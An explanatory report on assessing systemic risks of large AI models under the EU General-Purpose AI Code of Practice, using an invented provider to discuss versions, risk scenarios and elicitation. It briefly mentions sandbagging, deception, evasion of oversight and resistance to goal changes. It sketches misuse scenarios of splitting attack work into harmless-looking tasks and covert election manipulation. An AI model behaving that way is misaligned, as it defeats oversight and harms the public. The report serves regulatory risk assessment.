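# Assessing the systemic risks of an AI model under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

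## What the Code requires, and how a model differs from a product

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop large AI models. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose AI models. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, which have extra duties under Article 55 of the Act.

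Companies that sign this chapter, the Signatories, commit to assess each such model's systemic risks (roughly, the society-wide harm it could do) before release and for as long as it stays on the market. But people mostly use models through products, such as a chat app, a programming tool or a customer service assistant, and any harm usually comes through those products. The provider therefore has to draw conclusions about their risks from tests of the model.

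### Models and systems

Under the EU AI Act, these products are AI systems. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence the physical or virtual world. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different downstream systems.

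Recital 97 of the EU AI Act links the two definitions. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. They guide the interpretation of its articles but create no duties.) According to the recital, models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems themselves. To become a system, a model needs further components, and the recital's only example is a user interface.

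The assistant on an airline's website might use a language model that another company trained. The model turns text into more text. The airline adds a chat window, standing instructions that confine the conversation to flights, a connection to the booking database and a filter for abusive messages. The model and these additions together form the AI system that the customer talks to, and the airline is the downstream provider of that system. Another firm may put the same model into a programming tool with different instructions, far more computing power and no filter.

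The boundary between a model and a system is less clear than the example suggests. The Act has no general definition of an AI model, as JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* points out, so readers have to infer one from recital 97. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds the same weakness across governance frameworks, where definitions of a model are sparse and often derive from the definition of a system. It argues that this causes practical problems once regulators give model providers and system providers separate duties. The criticism is fair, since a filter that a developer runs on its own servers, in front of every customer's requests, could be called a safeguard of the model or a component of each customer's system. The Code's drafters reduce the problem by letting "model" cover versions with different tools and safeguards.

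Many companies provide both a model and a product built on it. When a provider builds its own model into a product and offers that product in the EU, the EU AI Act treats the model as placed on the market, and the duties for models continue to apply alongside those for systems. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. According to the European Commission, an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and usually has an interface, which makes it a system, so both sets of rules apply.

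### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

Under Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the succession of firms that build on a model and sell the result. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

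Reach and spread depend largely on how a model is distributed. A model that only its laboratory can use has very little of either. Although the law assigns systemic risk to models, its definition of that risk therefore already depends partly on products.

According to the European Commission's text of Article 51, a model falls under these rules if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes such capabilities once a developer has used more than 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP) to train the model. Each operation is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication. A hypothetical data centre that performs 10^18 of them per second would pass the threshold after about 116 days.

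The threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. In a statement that accompanies the European Commission's text, the experts who chaired the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it, add criteria other than compute, or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

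It is also disputed whether capability alone is enough to classify a model as posing systemic risk. Under the wording of Article 51, a model would count even if near-perfect guardrails kept it from causing large-scale harm. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues instead that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and exhibit systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. The second condition is sensible in spirit, but Article 51 does not state it. A provider that relied on it would also have to show that its guardrails hold in every product that uses the model, which comes close to the full assessment that classification is meant to trigger.

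### Capability, propensity, affordance and effect

Signatories evaluate four aspects of a model. The chapter's glossary defines none of them, so their meanings have to come from research usage and the lists of risk sources in Appendix 1.3.

A capability is what a model can do when someone prompts and equips it well. The appendix contains fourteen, including offensive cyber capabilities and the ability to evade human oversight. A propensity is what the model tends to do in given conditions, such as making up facts, discriminating, or using its capabilities to manipulate people. An affordance is what the model's configuration and surroundings let it do, through access to tools, computing power or physical systems. An effect is what then happens to people, companies or institutions. For example, the ability to find a security hole in a company's software is a capability. Any tendency to exploit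 the hole unasked is a propensity, the network connection needed to do so is an affordance, and the resulting theft of a customer database is an effect.

Capabilities are the easiest of these to measure, because researchers have long had formal models for them, in which an AI model's chance of success falls as the task gets harder relative to its ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that propensities lacked an equally simple formal treatment and proposes one, which contains a standard capability model as a special case. One of its test items offers a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50% and $500 with a probability of 1%. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. Two models that can both calculate these averages may still choose differently, with one taking the certain $10 and the other gambling on the $500. The researchers built benchmarks for four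 propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. Between AI systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in performance, so a capability score alone is not enough to predict how a model will behave in use.

Affordances are even harder to attribute to a model. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of whether existing benchmarks cover the Code's requirements, describes affordances as arising from the interaction between a model, its interface and its users. Under affordances and other risk sources, the appendix lists the degree of human oversight, the number of business users, and the number of people who use AI systems that contain the model, none of which a test of the model alone will reveal.

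### The four duties of Article 55

Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act places four duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, in addition to the documentation and copyright duties that every model provider has.

Under point (a), the provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Under point (b), the provider must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, placing on the market or use, along with the sources of those risks. Under point (c), it must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. Under point (d), it must ensure adequate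 cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The difference between points (a) and (b) matters for products. Under point (a), the provider evaluates and attacks the model itself. Point (b) concerns risk, which may come from use by the Signatory "or other actors", according to the glossary in the European Commission's text of the chapter. What the airline does with the model is therefore the developer's concern under point (b), even if no test under point (a) covered an airline's assistant. Even excellent tests of the model would not be enough to comply with the law, because the developer must also meet point (b).

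Article 55 contains no method for getting from the tests to the risks of use. Supplying one is largely the job of the Code.

### Legal status, signatories and dates

The Code is not law, but Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard requested by the Commission) exists. Only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity, which means that a provider that meets the standard is presumed to have met the legal duty. Following the Code is good evidence of compliance but does not give a provider immunity.

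Signing still has practical value. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for its purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), enforcement for Signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. A provider that doesn't sign must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. A provider that opts out of one chapter loses these benefits for that chapter. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years.

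The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter is optional for companies without a model in the systemic risk class, and the Commission does not show which chapters each of the 21 signed, so a company on the list may not have signed it. The list was longer at first, with 26 companies on 1 August 2025 according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta had announced beforehand that it would not sign.

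The duties bind every provider in the class, whether or not it signs the Code. They began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the rules for the first year. Its powers to request information, obtain access to models and recall them started on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 101, which covers fines for model providers, took effect on the same day because the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* exempts it from the 2025 start.

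### How the product enters a model assessment

The chapter addresses the gap between model and product in a recital called the "Principle of Contextual Risk Assessment and Mitigation". Under this recital, the chapter applies only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and not to AI systems. The Signatories nevertheless recognise that their assessment should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture, other software that may incorporate the model, and the computing resources available at inference time, when the model is answering or acting.

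The two sentences probably don't contradict each other, because the first establishes who owes the duty and the second establishes what that party has to examine. The developer of the airline's model is responsible only for the model, but it cannot assess the model properly without some idea of what people will build around it.

Each of the three items can change a result. Architecture determines, for example, whether a person reads the model's output or it goes straight into a database. Surrounding software can supply tools that the model lacked in the test. With more inference computing, a model can try a problem a hundred times, and it will solve some problems that it fails on a single try. The recital's own reason is that such factors shape the model's effects, for instance by changing how well the safeguards work.

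A recital carries little weight on its own, and "reasonably foreseeable" leaves a provider room to argue that it could not have expected a particular product. But the idea recurs in the binding parts of the European Commission's text. Appendix 3.2 commits Signatories to match the model's expected use context when they test it. Under Measure 10.1, they keep a detailed description of how AI systems integrate the model, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". That condition is the main weakness, because a developer knows its own chat app thoroughly but may know almost nothing about the airline's assistant, and the chapter places no general duty on the airline to tell it.

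### What system providers must do instead

The airline has no duties under Article 55. Fine-tuning the model would make it a model provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model providers. The airline must follow the Act's rules for systems: the bans on certain practices, the transparency duties (such as marking AI-generated content) and, if the product belongs to a "high-risk" category, much heavier requirements. High-risk systems include those for recruitment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices.

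In 2026 the EU postponed that heavier set of duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the authorities and procedures for checking compliance. The delay does not cover the other system duties. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, explains that most transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and that generative systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output. New bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse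 material or non-consensual intimate images have also applied since 2 December 2026.

The Omnibus did not change the start dates for model providers. For well over a year, the Commission can therefore enforce the duties for the most advanced models while the main requirements for high-risk products do not yet apply. This gap has limited significance, because the high-risk rules depend on a system's purpose and were never a second check on systemic risk. A general coding assistant that could help with a cyberattack, for example, may not fall into any high-risk category. For such a product, the model provider's assessment is the Act's main safeguard both before and after 2027.

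The Omnibus also changed who supervises some AI systems. The old Article 75, preserved in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, gave the AI Office powers to monitor an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose AI model. The amended Article 75, as published by the European Commission, gives the AI Office exclusive competence over such systems, including when the two providers are separate companies in the same corporate group. This competence also covers AI systems that are, or form part of, very large online platforms and search engines under the EU's Digital Services Act. The rule for a provider's own model has exceptions, including systems in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems of police, border authorities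 and financial institutions.

So when the company that trained the model also provides the chat app, the AI Office now supervises both and can compare the company's claims about the model with how the app behaves. A national market surveillance authority normally still supervises the airline's assistant. If that authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply any information it considers relevant within 30 days. Article 75 does not require the national authority to routinely tell the AI Office what it learns about downstream products.

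### The order of the assessment

Throughout a model's life, Signatories run light evaluations, for example automated ones, at trigger points that they set in advance. They monitor the model after release and take serious incidents into account. The full assessment comes on top of this. Signatories carry it out at least once before the model goes on the market, and again if the grounds for accepting its risks no longer hold or if its use or integration into AI systems changes materially. They need not repeat earlier work that still fits the model. Measure 1.2 sets the order:

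1. Identify the systemic risks that stem from the model (Commitment 2).
2. Analyse each of them (Commitment 3).
3. Determine whether the risks are acceptable (Measure 4.1).
4. If they are not, put safety or security mitigations in place (Commitments 5 and 6) and start again from step 1 (Measure 4.2).

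## Deciding which model versions, uses and risks to assess

Providers usually offer several versions of a model, such as faster and slower ones, ones fine-tuned for programming, and ones with different tools or filters. A provider has to decide which of these versions to assess before it can identify any risks.

### Which versions count as the model

In risk assessment, the chapter (European Commission, 2025) uses "model" to cover all versions that together constitute the systemic risk. The glossary names three groups: the most advanced versions, their counterparts with limited or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. The word "including" introduces this list, and the glossary defines it as marking a minimum, so a Signatory may add versions but may not drop any of the three groups.

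Brenholt, an invented provider, has trained one model and sells it in three ways. The first is an API (application programming interface), through which software from other companies, including the airline from the previous section, sends requests to the model. The second is a chat assistant, which runs a faster, cheaper version that can search the web and remember earlier conversations. The third is a coding agent, which runs a version that Brenholt fine-tuned for programming. The agent can change a customer's files, run commands and work for hours without anyone checking each step. Brenholt also keeps internal "helpful-only" counterparts of these versions, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests.

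The choice of version changes what a test result means. Suppose Brenholt tests three versions of its model on 100 tasks that require breaking into practice computers. In this invented example, the coding agent completes 9 tasks, its helpful-only counterpart with the same tools completes 62, and the chat assistant completes 4. The coding agent's score reflects both its ability and its safeguards, because it refused most of the tasks. The helpful-only version's score is closer to what an attacker could achieve after defeating the safeguards, so the 53-task difference depends entirely on those safeguards holding. The chat assistant's score is weak evidence because it had no command line. If Brenholt published only the coding agent's score, outsiders couldn't tell whether the model was unable to do the tasks or had refused them.

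Which version is the "most advanced" probably depends on the risk. The glossary doesn't settle this, but Measure 3.5, on access for external evaluators, refers to the most capable version "with regard to the systemic risk". On that reading, the coding agent is Brenholt's most advanced version for cyberattacks, while the chat assistant, tuned for long, friendly conversations, may be its most advanced version for persuasion. Brenholt then also needs a version of each without safeguards.

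The API is harder to handle because each customer may connect different tools, and the glossary counts a model with different tools as a different version. Brenholt cannot test hundreds of configurations, and the chapter does not clearly require it. A workable approach is to group customers by the tools and safeguards they use and test the riskiest configuration in each group.

### From a long list of risks to a short one

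Under Measure 2.1, the Signatory must include four "specified" risks in the assessment of every model and use a three-step process to find any others.

In the first step, the Signatory lists risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. It starts from five types of risk in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must also draw on the appendix's examples, which include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, threats to democratic processes and concentration of power. The Signatory also takes into account general research, information about its own and similar models (including incidents and near misses), and relevant information from the AI Office and other official bodies.

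Data from products can therefore shape the list before any test begins. In July 2026, the AI Office discussed with Signatories how information on real-world use could support risk assessments and complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Under a recital in the European Commission's text, Signatories should extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify risks, so Brenholt should consider how many people may use its coding agent later as well as how many use it now.

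The second step is to analyse each risk on the list. Appendix 1.2 treats the three parts of the legal definition as essential characteristics, starting with the link to high-impact capabilities. Six further characteristics count towards a risk being systemic: it may grow with the model's capabilities, grow with the model's reach, appear faster than anyone can respond, set off other risks, be hard to reverse, or let a few actors cause disproportionate damage. In the third step, the Signatory decides which risks are systemic.

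Brenholt might add the risk that its coding agent introduces the same subtle fault into the payment software of many banks. Only very capable models get such work with little supervision, so the risk is arguably specific to their capabilities. The fault would spread through many firms and could cascade. This could happen without anyone intending harm, and none of the four specified risks clearly covers it.

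Appendix 1.4 defines those four as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks** come from enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing the impact they can achieve.
- **Loss of control** means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its possible origins include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.
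- **Cyber offence** covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including through automated discovery of vulnerabilities and the scaling up of attacks.
- **Harmful manipulation** is the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers. The definition singles out long exchanges and people who cannot reasonably detect the influence.

The wording determines some of the evidence a provider needs. "Lowering the barriers" implies a comparison, so a test for the first or third risk has to show what people can do with the model that they could not do without it. Manipulation requires an audience, which a model reaches only through some product.

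### The dispute over fundamental rights

Fundamental rights are one of the five types of risk, but none of the four specified risks is mainly about them. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reported that discrimination was on the compulsory list in an earlier draft and became optional in the third draft of March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had Signatories "selecting" the risks significant enough to assess further.

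The main argument for the short list is legal. In their statement accompanying the European Commission's text, the chairs who led the drafting call the link to high-impact capabilities the core of the definition in Article 3(65). Much weaker models also produce biased outputs, so these are not specific to the most advanced models. A voluntary code cannot enlarge the law, and the Commission states in its questions and answers that the Code creates no duties beyond the Act. The drafters also argued that other laws deal better with these harms, naming the AI Act's own rules for systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

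CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, goes through those laws one by one:

- The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover only some products. They also require a system's provider to manage only those risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information, and redesigning a product may not remove a bias in the underlying model.
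- How the GDPR applies to AI models is still under discussion and partly depends on the individual case.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeepers" and requires no assessment of fundamental rights at all.

This account of the gaps is convincing, but it does not show that Article 55 is meant to fill them. CDT's direct response to the legal argument is weaker. It cites research in which larger models were more prejudiced against African American English, even though they understood the dialect better. This is evidence that the risk can grow with capability, which Appendix 1.2 treats as a contributing characteristic, but not that the risk is specific to the most advanced models, which is essential.

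The people who negotiated the Act objected as well. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues' *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission vice-president responsible, accuses the drafters of confusing which models the rules cover with which risks providers must assess. It argues that a model is covered because of either its capabilities or its size and reach, and that its provider must then assess all the systemic risks it poses, including those to fundamental rights and democracy. Recital 110 supports this reading because it names harmful bias and discrimination. But the letter quotes the part of Article 3(65) that lists health, safety and fundamental rights without addressing the opening words, which tie the risk itself to high-impact capabilities. A recital cannot override those words. The drafters' reading seems closer to the text, even if the negotiators intended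 something else.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* questions whether large-scale discrimination or manipulation should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. If hundreds of employers rely on one biased model, they will all err in the same direction, whether or not the model is at the frontier. The paper compares this to finance, where regulators look more at how institutions interact than at the properties of any single one. This is a good reason to amend the Act, but the Code's drafters could not act on it.

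*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, proposed shortening the list further by removing harmful manipulation. It argued that this risk depends heavily on how a product uses the model and is therefore hard to measure at the model level. The premise is largely right, but the same reasoning would remove much of cyber offence, which depends on tools. It is better to keep such risks and test the model in realistic product settings. The final Code kept manipulation on the list.

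It also made small concessions to the critics. Signatories now follow the process in Measure 2.1 instead of "selecting" risks, and they must consider discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression when they compile the first list. Benifei, who signed the letter, said that the negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. These provisions require a provider to consider such risks but do not guarantee a full assessment of them.

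Suppose a recruitment firm uses Brenholt's API to rank job applicants. Brenholt considers the risk of discrimination, concludes that older models pose it too, and drops it after the second step. The risk then gets no scenarios, dedicated tests or acceptance criteria under the Code. External evaluators won't necessarily look at it either, as civil society groups predicted for optional risks under the third draft in a joint letter published by CDT (2025). The recruitment firm's own duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. Until then, neither part of the AI Act requires anyone to test this product thoroughly for bias, although data protection and equality law still apply.

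Brenholt must at least describe its identification process in the Model Report, so the AI Office can question the decision. If the model's involvement leads to an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and the case counts as a serious incident, Brenholt must report it within 15 days of learning of that involvement. This applies even if the risk was not on its list. Brenholt must take the incident into account the next time it identifies risks.

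### Sources of risk in the model and around it

To analyse a risk, the Signatory also considers its possible sources. Appendix 1.3 lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 "affordances and other systemic risk sources". The third group mixes very different things. The table sorts the entries by where they lie, which the Code does not do.

| Where the source lies | Entries in Appendix 1.3 | What a test of the model alone can show |
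|---|---|---|
| In the model | The 14 capabilities; the 10 propensities; guardrails that attackers can remove; lack of explainability | A good deal, although tool use needs tools, and collusion needs other AI systems |
| With the provider | Scalability; release and distribution strategy; exposure to theft of the model; weak infrastructure security | Very little |
| In the product | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; level of human oversight; interactions with other AI models and systems; unsuitable uses | Only what the test reproduces |
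| In the wider world | Number of business users and end-users; balance between attackers and defenders; vulnerability of the social or natural environment | Nothing |

Some entries could go in a different row. Scalability, for example, depends partly on the model's size and partly on the provider's data centres. Even so, about 11 of the 13 entries in the last group mostly concern things outside the model.

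Brenholt can learn most of what it needs about these sources for its own products. It knows how many people use the chat assistant, which commands the coding agent may run, and how often customers let the agent work without approving each step. It knows much less about its API customers. It can count the airline's requests but not the passengers behind them, and it may not know whether staff read each answer. The Code's recitals encourage providers to cooperate with downstream companies, including by agreeing to share information. Where information is missing, Measure 7.3 requires Brenholt to explain in the Model Report its uncertainties and assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into systems.

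Interactions with other AI systems are the hardest source of risk for a single provider to assess. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes failures in which many institutions use models with similar training data and therefore make the same mistake at the same time. Each provider could find its own model acceptable even though the combination was dangerous. The paper also describes risks that arise when a model becomes part of a large platform, such as the Grok model's production of non-consensual intimate images at scale on the social network X. In such cases, how the platform spreads the output matters as much as the model's ability to produce it.

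### Writing scenarios that a team can test

A risk such as "cyber offence" is too broad to test. Measure 2.2 therefore requires "appropriate" scenarios for each identified risk. The glossary defines these only as scenarios in which the risk might materialise, and the Measure leaves their number and level of detail to the Signatory.

Risk modelling has to build on these scenarios, and testers have to match the skills of the attackers described in them. To support this work, a scenario should specify an actor, a model version, a product setting, the steps that lead to harm, and the harm. In scenarios about loss of control, the actor may be the model itself. The Code does not prescribe these five elements, but each has a practical use. The actor determines how much skill and money the testers should bring, while the version and setting determine which model they load and which tools they connect.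 The steps show which abilities to measure and where a safeguard could interrupt the sequence. Without a definite harm, nobody can estimate severity.

Brenholt's first scenario concerns cyber offence through the coding agent. A criminal group of three people can run existing attack software but cannot find new vulnerabilities. They buy several accounts for the agent and give it a command line on their own server. They present the work as authorised security testing and divide it into tasks that each look harmless. The agent finds an unknown flaw in a remote-access program that many hospitals use, and writes code to exploit it. The group uses the code to lock the records of 60 hospitals in four EU countries (both numbers are invented), and the hospitals cancel operations for a week.

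The second scenario concerns harmful manipulation through the API. A company offers a free companion app that runs on Brenholt's model and stores what users reveal about their lives. Six weeks before a national election, a political client pays the company to influence the app's users. The company changes the app's standing instructions, which users never see. Over many conversations, the model adapts political messages to each person's worries and presents these messages as a friend's opinion. About 400,000 people (again an invented figure) receive them, and some change their vote or decide not to vote.

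The two scenarios require different evidence. Brenholt runs the coding agent itself, so it can reproduce the setting of the first scenario almost exactly and could notice the suspicious accounts. In the second, another company controls the instructions, the memory and the audience. Brenholt would have to build an imitation of the app to test the model's role, and the number of people affected would remain an estimate.

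From the scenarios and the glossary, Brenholt can draw up its list of versions to test:

1. The coding agent as sold, with its tools and safeguards. This is the version that the criminal group would first encounter.
2. The helpful-only counterpart of the coding agent, with the same tools. It shows what the group could achieve if it got past the safeguards.
3. The API version with only the safeguards that no customer can switch off, plus instructions and a memory like those of the companion app.
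4. The helpful-only counterpart of the API version, in the same imitation of the app.
5. The chat assistant as sold, because it is in wide use. Its memory and conversational tuning also make it relevant to manipulation.
6. The helpful-only counterpart of the chat assistant, if early tests show that this version is the most persuasive one.

Brenholt could skip testing the first two versions for manipulation, and the chat assistant needs only a light check for cyberattacks. However, the glossary refers to versions that create the risk "in aggregate", so Brenholt should also consider combinations of versions. The criminals might plan an attack with the chat assistant and carry it out with the coding agent, and testing each separately would miss this.

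### The lighter route for similarly safe models

Some new models need less scrutiny than others. Appendix 2 of the European Commission's text lets a Signatory treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk by comparing it with a "safe reference model". *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents this as one of the clauses that keep the Code focused on the frontier.

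A reference model must have gone through the Code's full assessment process, with an acceptable result and a Model Report to the AI Office, unless it was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. The Signatory must also have sufficient insight into the model. It is assumed to have this for its own models and for any others about which it has all the necessary information, including the parameters. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

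The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. After identifying the risks, the Signatory does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the new model.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The Signatory may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
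3. No known difference in characteristics such as architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The web edition of the European Commission's text leaves architecture and affordances out of the third condition. This is a serious omission for products, because giving a model new tools changes its affordances.

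The Signatory must still identify risks, run benchmarks and write a Model Report that justifies the comparison. The requirements it avoids mostly concern outside scrutiny. It does not have to arrange independent external evaluations of the risk before release or give external evaluators free access afterwards. If the model qualifies as similarly safe for every identified risk, the Signatory also does not have to send the AI Office regular six-monthly updates. It does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe model.

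Equal benchmark scores are not enough to justify this when the new model goes into different products. Suppose Brenholt releases a small model, Brenholt Mini, and uses its 2025 model as the reference. Both succeed in 5% of attempts at a set of hard hacking tasks, so the second condition is met. But Mini costs a tenth as much to run, and Brenholt puts it into the coding agent, whereas the old model ran only in the chat assistant. An attacker who could pay for 10 attempts with the old model can now pay for 100. If the attempts are independent and the attacker can tell when one has worked, the chance of at least one success rises from about 40% (1 − 0.95^10) to more than 99% (1 − 0.95^100). These figures are invented, but the effect is real for any task that people can retry cheaply.

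Under the Code, Brenholt cannot rely on the scores alone. The move from a chat window to an agent with a command line probably creates a materially different scenario, and it certainly changes the model's affordances, so the claim should fail on the first or third condition. The duty to update Model Reports supports this conclusion. If Brenholt had moved its old model into the coding agent, that material change of use would have been a ground for a new full assessment, and it would be odd if the same move needed less scrutiny because the model was new.

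The first and third conditions are weak because they depend on what the provider foresees and knows. If Brenholt's only cyber scenario were "criminals use the model to carry out attacks", it would fit the chat assistant and the coding agent equally well, and Brenholt could report that nothing had materially changed. A scenario that named the product setting would show the difference. Vague scenarios make the exemption easier to claim, and a successful claim removes the independent evaluators who might have noticed the problem. Before accepting a claim, the AI Office should ask for both models' scenarios side by side, and for benchmark results with the tools that the new product will provide.

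## Bringing out what the model can do in its expected use

When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Elicitation is the technical work of removing these obstacles, so that any remaining failure is better evidence of inability. Brenholt has its scenarios and its list of versions, and now has to decide how much effort to put into elicitation for each.

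### What Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3.2 require

Measure 3.2 commits Signatories to evaluations that are at least state of the art, in every modality relevant to the risk, such as text or images. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the chapter places the state of the art beyond best practice, so matching what other leading developers accept as good is not enough. The methods must suit the model and the risk. The Measure's examples include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (in which testers play the attacker), simulations, and human uplift studies, which usually compare what people achieve with and without the model. Signatories must also do open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

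Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's text requires testers to minimise under-elicitation, meaning results below what the model could achieve, and deception by the model, such as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance, for instance by a model that recognises a test). The appendix suggests adapting prompts, tools, scaffolding, rate limits and computing power at inference, and fine-tuning the model. At a minimum, testers must match the expected use context, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tools, and the elicitation skill of the misusers in the risk scenario.

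A test that matches the misuser's setup can be quite different from one that matches the product. The criminals in Brenholt's first scenario can buy accounts for the coding agent, but they could also connect the API to attack software they found online. Brenholt needs to test both the agent as sold and the best attack setup, because the first test alone would miss the API route and the second would show little about harm from ordinary use, such as the same subtle fault in the payment software of many banks. Even both tests may fall short of the general duty to minimise under-elicitation, although the glossary keeps that duty reasonable by limiting it to the range of abilities that "can likely be attained".

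### Which products count

Two kinds of integration inform the expected use context. The first is any integration "planned or considered" for the model. If Brenholt's product team is weighing a version of the agent that controls a web browser, that integration counts before anyone has decided to build it. The second is any integration that companies currently use for similar models, if the Signatory knows of it and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model. Companion apps on rival models therefore count for Brenholt, because it knows of them and sells an API that a customer could use to build one. A ban in its terms of use probably would not exclude this use unless Brenholt also enforced the ban.

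A provider could not easily use the words "known to the Signatory" to plead ignorance of a common type of product. Measure 3.1 requires Signatories to gather general information about each risk, with web searches and market analyses among the suggested methods, and Measure 3.2 requires them to use that information when they design evaluations.

Products that nobody has thought of yet are harder to account for, especially when the model is far ahead of the market. A "similar model" must have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances, so a model that far ahead may have no similar models, leaving only the provider's own plans to define its expected use.

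Outsiders can quickly find a better setup. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, where an AI agent has to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The model scored 42% with a scaffold called CORE-Agent and 33% with HAL's general-purpose scaffold, according to HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. About a week after HAL released its results, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that the model did far better with a scaffold using Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding tool, and HAL's page *Claude Code* gives a score of 78%. After correcting a few grading errors, the team declared the benchmark solved, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Appendix 3.2 would have covered Claude Code because it was already on the market, but the next such tool may not exist when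 the provider runs its tests.

The Code deals with unforeseen products only indirectly. Open-ended testing may turn up a use that nobody planned. Signatories can also set new affordances or more inference compute as trigger points for light evaluations. The safety margin under Measure 4.1 must also account for under-elicitation and later improvements. The chapter doesn't specify the size of this margin, and measurements from recent years suggest that no single figure would work.

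### Prompts, fine-tuning and tools

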